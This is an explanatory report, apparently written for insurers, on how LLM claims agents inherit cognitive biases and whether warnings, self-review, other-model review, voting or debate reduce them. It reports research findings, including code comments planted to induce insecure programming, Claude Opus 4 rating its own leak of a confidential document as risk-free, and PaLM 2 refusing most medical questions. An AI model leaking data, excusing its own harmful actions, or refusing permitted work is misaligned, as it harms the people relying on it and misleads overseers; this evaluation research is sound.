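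Examples helped GPT-4 too. On questions hinting that the doctor had recently seen a similar patient, showing it one example of the mistake raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 74.2%, slightly above its score on the original questions. But PaLM 2 refused to answer 94.4% of the questions after one example and 99.5% after two, because the requests for medical advice set off its safety filters. Two other models gave more missing or nonsensical answers. An insurer that tries this should count refusals as well as errors.

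In another test, examples of biased and unbiased answers made a stronger model much less accurate. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, added misleading sentences to questions about finance, medicine and law. The finance questions asked whether a statement from the US central bank pointed towards tighter or looser policy. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 61.5% across the different misleading sentences. An explicit warning raised it to 72.0%, but the examples lowered it to 24.5%.

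Guessing between two possible answers would score about 50%, so GPT-4o's score of 24.5% suggests that the examples made it follow the misleading hints more often, unless it often failed to give a usable answer. Models may copy the mistakes they are shown as examples, just as they imitated research summaries in earlier experiments. However, the same method raised the score of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 62.0% to 70.3%.

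In Lyu and colleagues' own method, self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, a model splits the question into sentences, marks any that might cause bias, names the bias and rewrites those sentences. It repeats the process until it finds nothing more to change. GPT-4o's accuracy on the finance questions rose to 95.0% with this method, compared with 92.5% after a single rewrite, as in BiasBuster. The extra steps helped the older GPT-3.5 more, which scored 62.0% after a single rewrite and 85.3% with the full method.

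These are the largest accuracy gains from any of the designs, but the test suited rewriting unusually well. The researchers had added the triggers as separate sentences, so a model could delete them without losing anything it needed. The reported results cover only questions with triggers, so they do not show how often rewriting spoils a neutral question.

Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues combined detection and warning in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, presented in 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on AI agents. They took 937 yes-or-no questions and made three biased versions of each. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks for the model's opinion. In the other two, the same wrong answer is attributed to a recent news article or to "everyone else".

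In the first stage, the suggestions lowered the accuracy of all five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The user's own opinion did the most damage. In the second stage, models that could look up Wikipedia articles about biases tried to recognise the triggers. The team scored them with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of a detector's labels that are right, with recall (R), the share of real cases it finds:

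F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Type of question | F1 of the best detector, QwQ |
|---|---|
| "Everyone else" | 1.00 |
| News article | 0.91 |
| No trigger | 0.65 |
| User's opinion | 0.12 |

The detector was almost useless against the most harmful trigger, the user's opinion, which it usually classified as harmless. These errors also explain most of the low score for questions without a trigger. A detector that recognised every neutral question but also labelled nearly every user's opinion neutral would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. The actual score of 0.65 is therefore compatible with very few false alarms. The perfect score for "everyone else" is less impressive because every question of that type contained the same sentence.

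In the third stage, QwQ read its own diagnosis of a biased question and wrote a warning, which Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues placed after the question. Average accuracy rose for all five models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 scored higher than they had on the original questions with no trigger. The team suggests that the warnings made the models reason more carefully.

A simpler explanation is that if the suggested answer to a yes-or-no question is always wrong, a warning against it reveals the right one. A model that always rejected the suggestion would score 100% in this experiment, but only 20% if the suggestions came from policyholders who were right 80% of the time. The team added warnings only to biased questions, so the experiment does not show how many right answers the warnings would have changed to wrong ones on other questions. The medical exam has the same problem, though less severely,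 because ruling out one of four or five options still leaves several.

### How a warning can do harm

A warning can make a model disregard information that matters. In one of their triggers, Lyu and colleagues told the model that the answer was Option B for 70% of the questions and Option A for 30%. The figures were misleading, but the model had no way to tell. If they had been true, and the text of a question favoured A by two to one, the odds would still have been 70 to 60 for B. A model that ignored the figures would have shown base-rate neglect.

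In another trigger, Lyu and colleagues threatened the model with severe punishment for wrongly choosing A and none for wrongly choosing B. They treat this as a test of loss aversion, but unequal penalties are a good reason to prefer one option when in doubt. If an insurer faces a fine for wrongly refusing a claim but only a small loss for wrongly paying one, a warning that made its agent ignore this difference would cost the insurer money.

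A warning can also make a model overcorrect. In Sumita and colleagues' test, GPT-4 slightly preferred longer answers before a warning and slightly preferred shorter ones after it. That change was tiny and arguably an improvement. The danger is greater when a warning describes the human bias and the model's bias runs the other way, as the framing bias did on average in Kraishan's tests. Most experiments on warnings used GPT-4o or older models, so they offer little guidance on this risk.

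A detector also raises false alarms. If 5% of letters contain a misleading figure, a detector with the same error rates as the fraud-screening program described earlier would give about two unnecessary warnings for every useful one. An unnecessary warning is harmless if the agent still reaches the same decision, but the insurer has to test whether it does.

That test needs each case with and without the trigger, and both versions with and without the warning. It also needs cases where the suspicious information is relevant. This invented example uses a crude warning, "Ignore any sums paid by other insurers." In the last letter, the neighbour was responsible for the leak, and his insurer has already paid the policyholder €500 towards her floor. Her own insurer must subtract that amount from its payment.

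| What the letter mentions | Owed | Proposal without the warning | Proposal with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other payment | €3,200 | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| €9,000 to a neighbour after a fire | €3,200 | €4,100 | €3,200 |
| €500 already paid towards this floor | €2,700 | €2,700 | €3,200 |

The warning would score perfectly on a consistency test that used only the first two letters, but on the third letter it causes an overpayment of €500. If irrelevant and relevant payments are equally common in real letters, the warning causes as many errors as it prevents, though it still saves money because the errors it prevents are larger. In theory, the tailored warning shown earlier avoids this problem because it allows amounts that concern the same damage, but only if the agent can tell which amounts those are.

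## Asking the model to review its own decision

In self-review, the insurer sends a proposal, such as €4,100 for the kitchen floor, back to the model that made it for a second look. A warning, by contrast, has to be ready before anyone knows what the agent will propose. Self-review requires one more message, but no second model or extra staff. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as a search result or being told that its answer was wrong. The results range from large gains to large losses, depending mainly on how easily the model can check its answer, how often its first answers are right, and how the request presents the proposal.

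### Four ways to ask

The simplest way to ask a model to review its decision is with an open question. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) recommends asking the model exactly that after it answers. The model usually replies with a list of possible errors, missing evidence and alternatives, so someone still has to judge whether to change the decision.

A rating is easier to automate. The agent scores its own proposal from 0 to 10 for correctness or risk, and a program blocks any proposal on the wrong side of a threshold or refers it for review. This can stop a wrong payment, but it doesn't determine what the correct payment is.

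*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses a keep-or-change prompt for arithmetic that tells the model to act as a verifier and treat its previous answer as the default. The model replies KEEP, or CHANGE with a new answer if it finds a concrete contradiction. This check can be too cautious. OLMo-3-7B, a small model, first solved 533 of 1,319 school maths problems. The check left those 533 answers correct but fixed none of the 786 wrong ones. In 432 cases the program kept the first answer by default, without an explicit KEEP from the model.

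The most elaborate request has the model write checking questions and answer them one by one before it revises its decision. For the burst-pipe claim, the questions might be "What is the total on the invoice?", "How much does the policyholder pay herself?" and "Whose loss does the €9,000 relate to?" Chain-of-Verification, a method from 2023, works this way.

### The case for self-review

Hills took his question from research on human decisions. In one experiment he cites, people estimated a fact, considered how they might be wrong, and estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as when people simply estimated twice. Hills argues that something similar should work for language models. A model may have learned facts that count against its answer without using them, because it tends to produce the most typical response. Asking for objections brings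 those facts into the conversation, where they can affect what the model writes next.

He demonstrates this in three conversations with GPT-4o. In one, the model assigned words to two names, giving "home" and "children" to Sara and "management" and "salary" to John. When he asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another, it answered a medical question about an invented disorder as if the disorder existed, then noted after the same question that it seemed to be fictional. In the third, it described research showing that too much choice puts people off choosing, and mentioned the conflicting evidence only when prompted.

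Hills ran each conversation more than ten times and got similar results. But every example began with a flawed answer, so the examples do not show what happens when a model reviews a sound one. Two of the printed replies open with "Yes, I could be wrong". A model that always said this would look just as perceptive in these examples, but it would also cast doubt on a correct payment of €3,200.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because it counts both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it spoils, on three sets of difficult questions. With checking questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. With RARR, a method that looks up evidence with a search tool, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%. RARR's advantage may come from the search rather than from the model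 reviewing its own answers.

Those rates would not suit an agent that is usually right. If it gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, checking questions with these rates would correct about 41 wrong payments and make about 68 right ones wrong. RARR would correct 47 and make about 41 wrong, a small net gain.

One of the benchmark's largest average gains was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where checking questions raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4% across the models tested. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower initial score suggests that many first answers were unusable, perhaps because of their format, and a better first prompt might have fixed them. Other methods lowered accuracy. Reflexion, in which a model writes notes on its failures and tries again, reduced average accuracy on school maths from 86.5% to 67.6% when it had no outside tools.

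Newer models have also benefited from self-review, most when they can check an answer against explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding such values is hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. On average across the models, review removed about two-thirds of the errors on this task and made very few right answers wrong.

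The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 depend heavily on the task. The last two columns give the paper's counts as recovery and disruption rates.

| Task | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
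| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On the expert exam, review changed 77% of the right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because 89% of the first answers were wrong. The paper reports these losses as 8.5% of all questions, which makes them look much smaller. A model that abandons most of its right answers probably had little basis for them, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence that it can recognise mistakes.

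Stav and colleagues also found that review helped more on kinds of questions that two other models had rated as easier to verify. The burst-pipe payment is easy to verify because it takes one subtraction, though ordinary code can do that too. It is much harder to check whether a policyholder's account of a theft is believable, and self-review is less useful there.

Without a clear standard, a model may revise its decision for no good reason. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. The other four models improved at the same game, so reviewing clues does not always hurt performance. An insurer can easily watch for this problem by counting how often reviews change a decision.

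### Repairs and damage in larger tests

Doubts about self-review go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request to review seems to have led the model to switch to them.

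Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review. The model therefore never reviewed an answer that was already right, so the disruption rate was zero by design. An insurer cannot do this, because it needs the review to find out which payments are right.

An earlier study gave the model fuller instructions in the review than in the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original request, the model scored 81.8% on a writing task without a review and 75.1% after one. The lesson for the insurer is to improve the original request before adding a review.

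Zhang's study is the broadest recent test, covering 29 models that anyone can download and run. It used yes-or-no questions about a passage, school maths problems, and questions about whether a correlation supports a causal claim. Not every model took every test. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal claims. None of the models was a leading commercial one, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

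The net change in accuracy can obscure how many answers a model corrected and how many it made wrong. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 1.1 percentage points on the reading questions, but it had corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. On maths, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

That 25.5-point gain is less impressive than it looks. In Zhang's test, Llama-3.1-8B solved only 17.4% of the maths problems on its first attempt, while in Tie and colleagues' benchmark the same model solved 81.6% of a sample from the same set without review. Something in Zhang's set-up, perhaps the length limit or the required format, probably lowered the first score. If so, a better first request would have produced most of the gain without review.

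Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the university-level materials science questions in *MatSciBench*, look for problems in their answers, and revise them. Review worsened 342 answers and improved 233, which lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. It corrected roughly 14% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 10% of the right ones, but accuracy still fell because about twice as many first answers were right as wrong.

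In 69.6% of the cases where review turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model had reported a problem that did not exist. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were unchanged. Accuracy fell most on easy questions (2.6 points) and least on hard ones (1.1 points), where fewer first answers were right. Letting the models run Python code instead improved accuracy for four of the five, which suggests that running a calculation outside the model is often more useful than asking the model to review its answer.

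### A gate that decides when to revise

Since some reviews help and others do harm, Zhang built a gate, a small program meant to predict whether a first answer is worth revising before any review takes place. Zhang first ran a model on questions with known answers and recorded whether revision corrected, spoiled or did not affect each answer. Zhang then trained the gate to predict these outcomes from information such as the model's confidence and whether its answer was in the expected format. The model revises only if the gate predicts enough benefit. Otherwise the first answer stands and the insurer saves the cost of the review.

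The gate has to beat two simpler policies: keeping every first answer and revising every answer. The table shows accuracy under all three.

| Model and task | Keep first answers | Revise everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, causal claims | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

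For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a harmful review into a useful one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it added almost nothing to the gain from revising everything. It left Qwen3-Coder-30B at its original accuracy, missing a gain of nearly 28 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it prevented a large drop in accuracy, but the result was still slightly worse than with no review.

Zhang therefore also chose one of the three policies separately for each model and task. Even so, accuracy fell below that of the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. The real results could be somewhat worse, because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions it had not learned from.

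An insurer would need a few thousand settled claims with known correct payments to build a similar gate, and might have to rebuild it after changing the model. A gate that relies on confidence would also miss biased proposals that the agent makes with high confidence.

### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

Models can stick to a first answer too firmly and can also give it up too easily. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) showed both tendencies in one experiment. The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". The message also gave advice attributed to a fictional second model and stated that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or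 gave no opinion, and Gemma then made its final choice.

Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and no advice was given, the model never changed it. The team had designed the questions so that about a quarter of the first answers would be wrong, so a review under these conditions would have corrected none of those errors.

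In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and the experimenters sometimes replaced its correct answer with a wrong one. The model changed the false answer in 74.5% of trials and its own answer in only 8.8%. Seeing an answer made the model more confident in it, but the model could still correct an obvious error.

Contrary advice had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. Suppose the model is 80% sure of option A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends B. The chance that A is right should fall to

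0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

This is a drop of 17 points, and the model should stay with A. If it overreacts by the average factor, its confidence in A drops by about 43 points, to about 37%, and it switches to B.

Kumaran and colleagues found a similar preference for visible answers in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. These two tendencies mean that an insurer's review can fail in two ways. An agent that sees its €4,100 figure and receives no objection may confirm it, while an agent with the right answer may drop it because the review message sounds like criticism.

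### Leniency towards earlier work

Where a decision appears in the conversation also affects how strictly a model judges it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and then rate it. In one setup, the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another, the model wrote the code, and the user asked for the rating in the next message. For comparison, the team put the same code in a user message in a new conversation.

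AUROC measures how well the ratings separate code that passed its tests from code that failed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working program gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in the previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. Ratings rose more for faulty code than for working code, which is especially bad for a check meant to catch faulty code.

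Leniency can also let dangerous decisions through. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files to encourage insecure programming, and kept the cases where a model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting code when the approval request followed its own work in the conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking it. Large shifts towards leniency were five to ten times as common as large shifts towards strictness.

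Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated the code did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model who had written the code also made little difference, usually less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias depended on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. It mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's code, even if the conversation made the code look like its own. An insurer that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of old proposals from another system could therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own proposals.

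Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar gap in correcting errors, which he calls the self-correction blind spot. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's reply, and let the model continue. The blind spot is

1 − (share corrected in the model's reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

Models can fail to correct errors in their own replies that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that were not trained to reason at length. At that average, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 28 of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

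Training data may explain the blind spot. Ordinary training conversations rarely contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" that introduce a correction, while the examples used to train reasoning models contain many. Training one model on about 5,300 examples of corrected errors cut its blind spot by 76%.

Tests with planted errors probably overstate how much it helps to present a model's answer as the user's. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have been able to catch the rest. Not every experiment finds a large blind spot, either. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that many openly available models corrected errors planted in their own reasoning, sometimes without mentioning them.

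### Starting a fresh conversation

The most practical remedy for leniency is to review each proposal in a new conversation. A program copies the claim file and the proposed payment into a user message and leaves out the agent's earlier replies. The reviewer is the same model, but nothing in the conversation makes the proposal look like its own work. Adding a sentence such as "another system proposed this" is not enough if the proposal stays in the agent's previous reply.

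Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models reject an error more often when it also appears outside their own reasoning. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some versions, they also repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, this raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the step within the model's own reasoning had little effect, so the gain did not come merely from drawing attention to it.

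But the final answers hardly became more accurate. Before the team moved the false step, the models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the error, so the move mainly made them report it. This is useful to an insurer if a program or a claims handler acts on the reviewer's objection, but it is weaker evidence that more payments will be right. Unlike the team, an insurer would not know which step was false, though it could at least move the final sum.

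The label on the copied proposal also matters. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, models accepted a false claim from a stored memory 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% of the time when told to treat the memory as true and not verify it. The insurer should therefore avoid presenting the €4,100 as an approved figure or a trusted record.

### Hiding the first answer

A reviewer in a fresh conversation still sees the proposed sum. The insurer can also hide the sum, have the model settle the claim again from the file, and use a program to compare the two amounts. This avoids the extra confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found when a model could see its earlier answer. In their experiment, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and it received no advice. The model was also more likely to change answers it had been less sure of, so a difference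 between the two amounts is a reasonable sign that a claim needs attention.

However, a changed answer is not necessarily a correction. Some of the changes came from random variation between runs, and the 32.5% figure also includes cases where the model followed bad advice. If the second run proposes €3,200, the insurer knows that one of the sums is wrong but not which one. It should refer the claim or compare both sums with the policy, because automatically taking the newer sum would replace some correct payments with wrong ones. Both runs may also agree on the wrong sum, €4,100, if the neighbour's figure misleads them both.

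### Wording the request and leaving room to answer

The request should not imply that the proposal is wrong. Zhang compared five instructions on the reading questions, using the same first answers from 11 models each time. All five lowered accuracy on average. The least harmful was a neutral request to double-check the answer, which told the model to change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Instructions that encouraged switching more strongly made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

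General suspicion did not help in Chen and colleagues' experiment either. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the false step in 16.7% of cases when asked to audit its reasoning. When told only that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it did so in 3.3%. An insurer might combine neutral wording with a specific task:

> Here are a claim file and a proposed payment of €4,100. The proposal may be right or wrong. Work out the payment from the invoice and the policy, and state which documents support each step. Then reply KEEP, or CHANGE followed by the correct amount.

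The calculation comes before the verdict because models can review their answers better when they have room to work through the problem. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies. The limit was set in tokens, the pieces of text that models process, which are usually a little shorter than a word. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

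The same change turned a loss of 2.6 points into a gain of 3.8 for the larger Qwen3-8B. In Jittham's experiment on hotel reviews, by contrast, objections turned far more right answers wrong than they corrected. A strict limit on the reply can make a model look more easily swayed than it is, or hide its ability to correct itself.

Lee's result does not show that pushback is a good way to start a review. The models first answered with a single letter, so the longer reply was their first chance to reason. Lee did not test how accurate they would have been if they had reasoned from the start. Extra reasoning did not help in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the task was to judge finished work rather than to replace an answer given without reasoning.

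The benefit also depends on how accurate the first answers are. Under Lee's break-even rule, which follows from the net-change formula, a review raises accuracy only if the share of right first answers is below r/(r + d). For Qwen3-4B with full replies, this limit is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so its accuracy rose. A claims agent that is right 90% of the time before review would lose accuracy if r and d were the same.

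None of these arrangements removes the information that triggered the bias. A fresh conversation leaves out the agent's earlier replies but still contains the letter about the neighbour's €9,000. Most of the experiments studied ordinary errors, and none compared reviewed decisions with and without an irrelevant number in the file. The insurer therefore has to repeat its paired test on the reviewed payments, including those where the first proposal was right.

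## Having other models review the decision

When a model reviews its own decision, the neighbour's €9,000 may bias it a second time, whereas a different model might not be affected. If the insurer uses other models, it pays for extra runs and has to decide what happens when the models disagree. The benefit depends mainly on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### Three designs

The simplest design adds one reviewer. When the agent proposes paying €4,100, a program sends the claim file and the proposal to a second model, which accepts the proposal or objects with a reason. The program then pays the claim, returns it to the agent with the objection, or refers it to a claims handler.

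On a voting panel, several models (or several runs of one model) each use the same file to settle the claim independently. A program compares the amounts and pays the one that most of them chose. If no amount has a majority, it refers the claim.

A debate starts like a panel, but each model then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may change its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a program counts the final answers or another model decides. Some debates include a devil's advocate instructed to argue against the proposal. The devil's advocate will also argue against a correct figure of €3,200, so this design works only if the agent can reject bad objections.

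### What independence is worth

Suppose the agent and a reviewer each settle 10% of claims wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1% of claims. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on 5%. The table gives the results for 1,000 claims, assuming that when both models are wrong, they reach the same sum.

| Errors in common | Both right | Models disagree | Both wrong |
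|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Half | 850 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 900 | 0 | 100 |

A reviewer whose errors are independent of the agent's exposes 90 of the agent's 100 wrong payments, and one that shares half the agent's errors exposes 50. In both cases, half the disagreements are false alarms, because the two models are equally accurate. If the insurer always used the reviewer's sum, it would introduce as many errors as it corrected, so it should refer disagreements, as in self-review.

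Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, sharing half the errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

### How often models err together

Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options may simply be more tempting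 than others, but a reviewing model that is also wrong would still be more likely than chance to agree with the first model's error.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Choosing the best model from a second company therefore does not guarantee an independent review.

Kim and colleagues also used strong models to grade other models' answers. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions that they had themselves got wrong. An insurer whose reviewing model is weaker than its agent should therefore expect many false alarms.

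Newer models show similar correlations. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, on a mixture of standard questions. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same statements, then read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

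Under the formula, if two models each err on 10% of cases, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of cases both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the reviewer's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 cuts that share to 2.9%. An insurer should therefore look first for an accurate reviewer, and then for one from another model family.

The insurer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. It could ask both models, in separate runs, whether it owes more than €3,500 and whether it owes €3,500 or less. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. This test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

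Larger panels add less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

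The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are matters of opinion. A panel might do better on claims that a policy settles clearly.

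Knowing how correlated the errors are between each pair of models is not enough to predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. Suppose three models each err on 10% of claims, and any two of them have half their errors in common. The majority is wrong on 5% of claims if those common errors are the same for every pair, but on 15% if they are different for each pair, which is worse than any single model.

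Chen found a similar problem in a larger test of 67 models from 21 providers. All of them got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2%. An insurer therefore has to test the whole panel together on settled claims, and compare it with the panel's best member.

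### Voting or debating

Debate usually beats a single model, but much of that gain comes from having several answers. To separate this effect from that of discussion, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, counted the votes of five copies of a model before any discussion, then let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds under three arrangements. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of questions.

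| Model | One copy | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the whole difference between voting and debate comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate overall scored 76%. Their averages on the other six sets were almost identical (73.2% and 73.4%). With Llama, voting beat the best debate on six of the seven sets.

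Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which an agent adds each answer it reads to a running count. Suppose an agent's count is 6 for €3,200, the correct sum, and 4 for €4,100, so it is 60% sure of the correct sum. A peer with the same belief has a 60% chance of answering €3,200, which would raise the agent's belief in that sum to 7/11, or 64%. If the peer answers €4,100 instead, that belief falls to 6/11, or 55%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 60%. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, so discussion changes individual beliefs without improving them on average.

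This argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons, which supporters of debate would dispute. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the argument with a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

A fair comparison of debate and voting should also give both methods the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Across 23 fairly small models and four tasks, debate averaged 84.4%, voting 84.8% and a single answer 80.4%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents reread one another's answers.

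Discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong, with almost all of the gain coming in the first exchange, but extra votes were at least as effective. This was also true for teams of three different models, which scored 88.4% when they debated and 89.4% when they voted. Assigning each agent a personality, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy.

Stronger models may benefit more from discussion. In tests of legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better when they had to agree on an answer, while models with 8 billion did better when they voted. But when Choi and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, voting did as well as the best debate.

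### How agents follow one another

Debate can do harm when agents give way just because others disagree. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this by hiding which agent had given which answer. Debate instructions normally label one answer as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. On medical exam questions where the two differed, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, it switched 51.2% of the time and kept its own answer 48.8% of the time. The peer was a copy of the same model, so its answers were no more likely to be right.

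Removing the labels reduced how often a wrong peer made a right answer wrong by 64.3%, but reduced how often a right peer corrected a wrong answer by only 14.9%. The labels biased agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, and towards their own in the other two. An insurer that uses debate should remove the labels, since this only requires changing the instructions.

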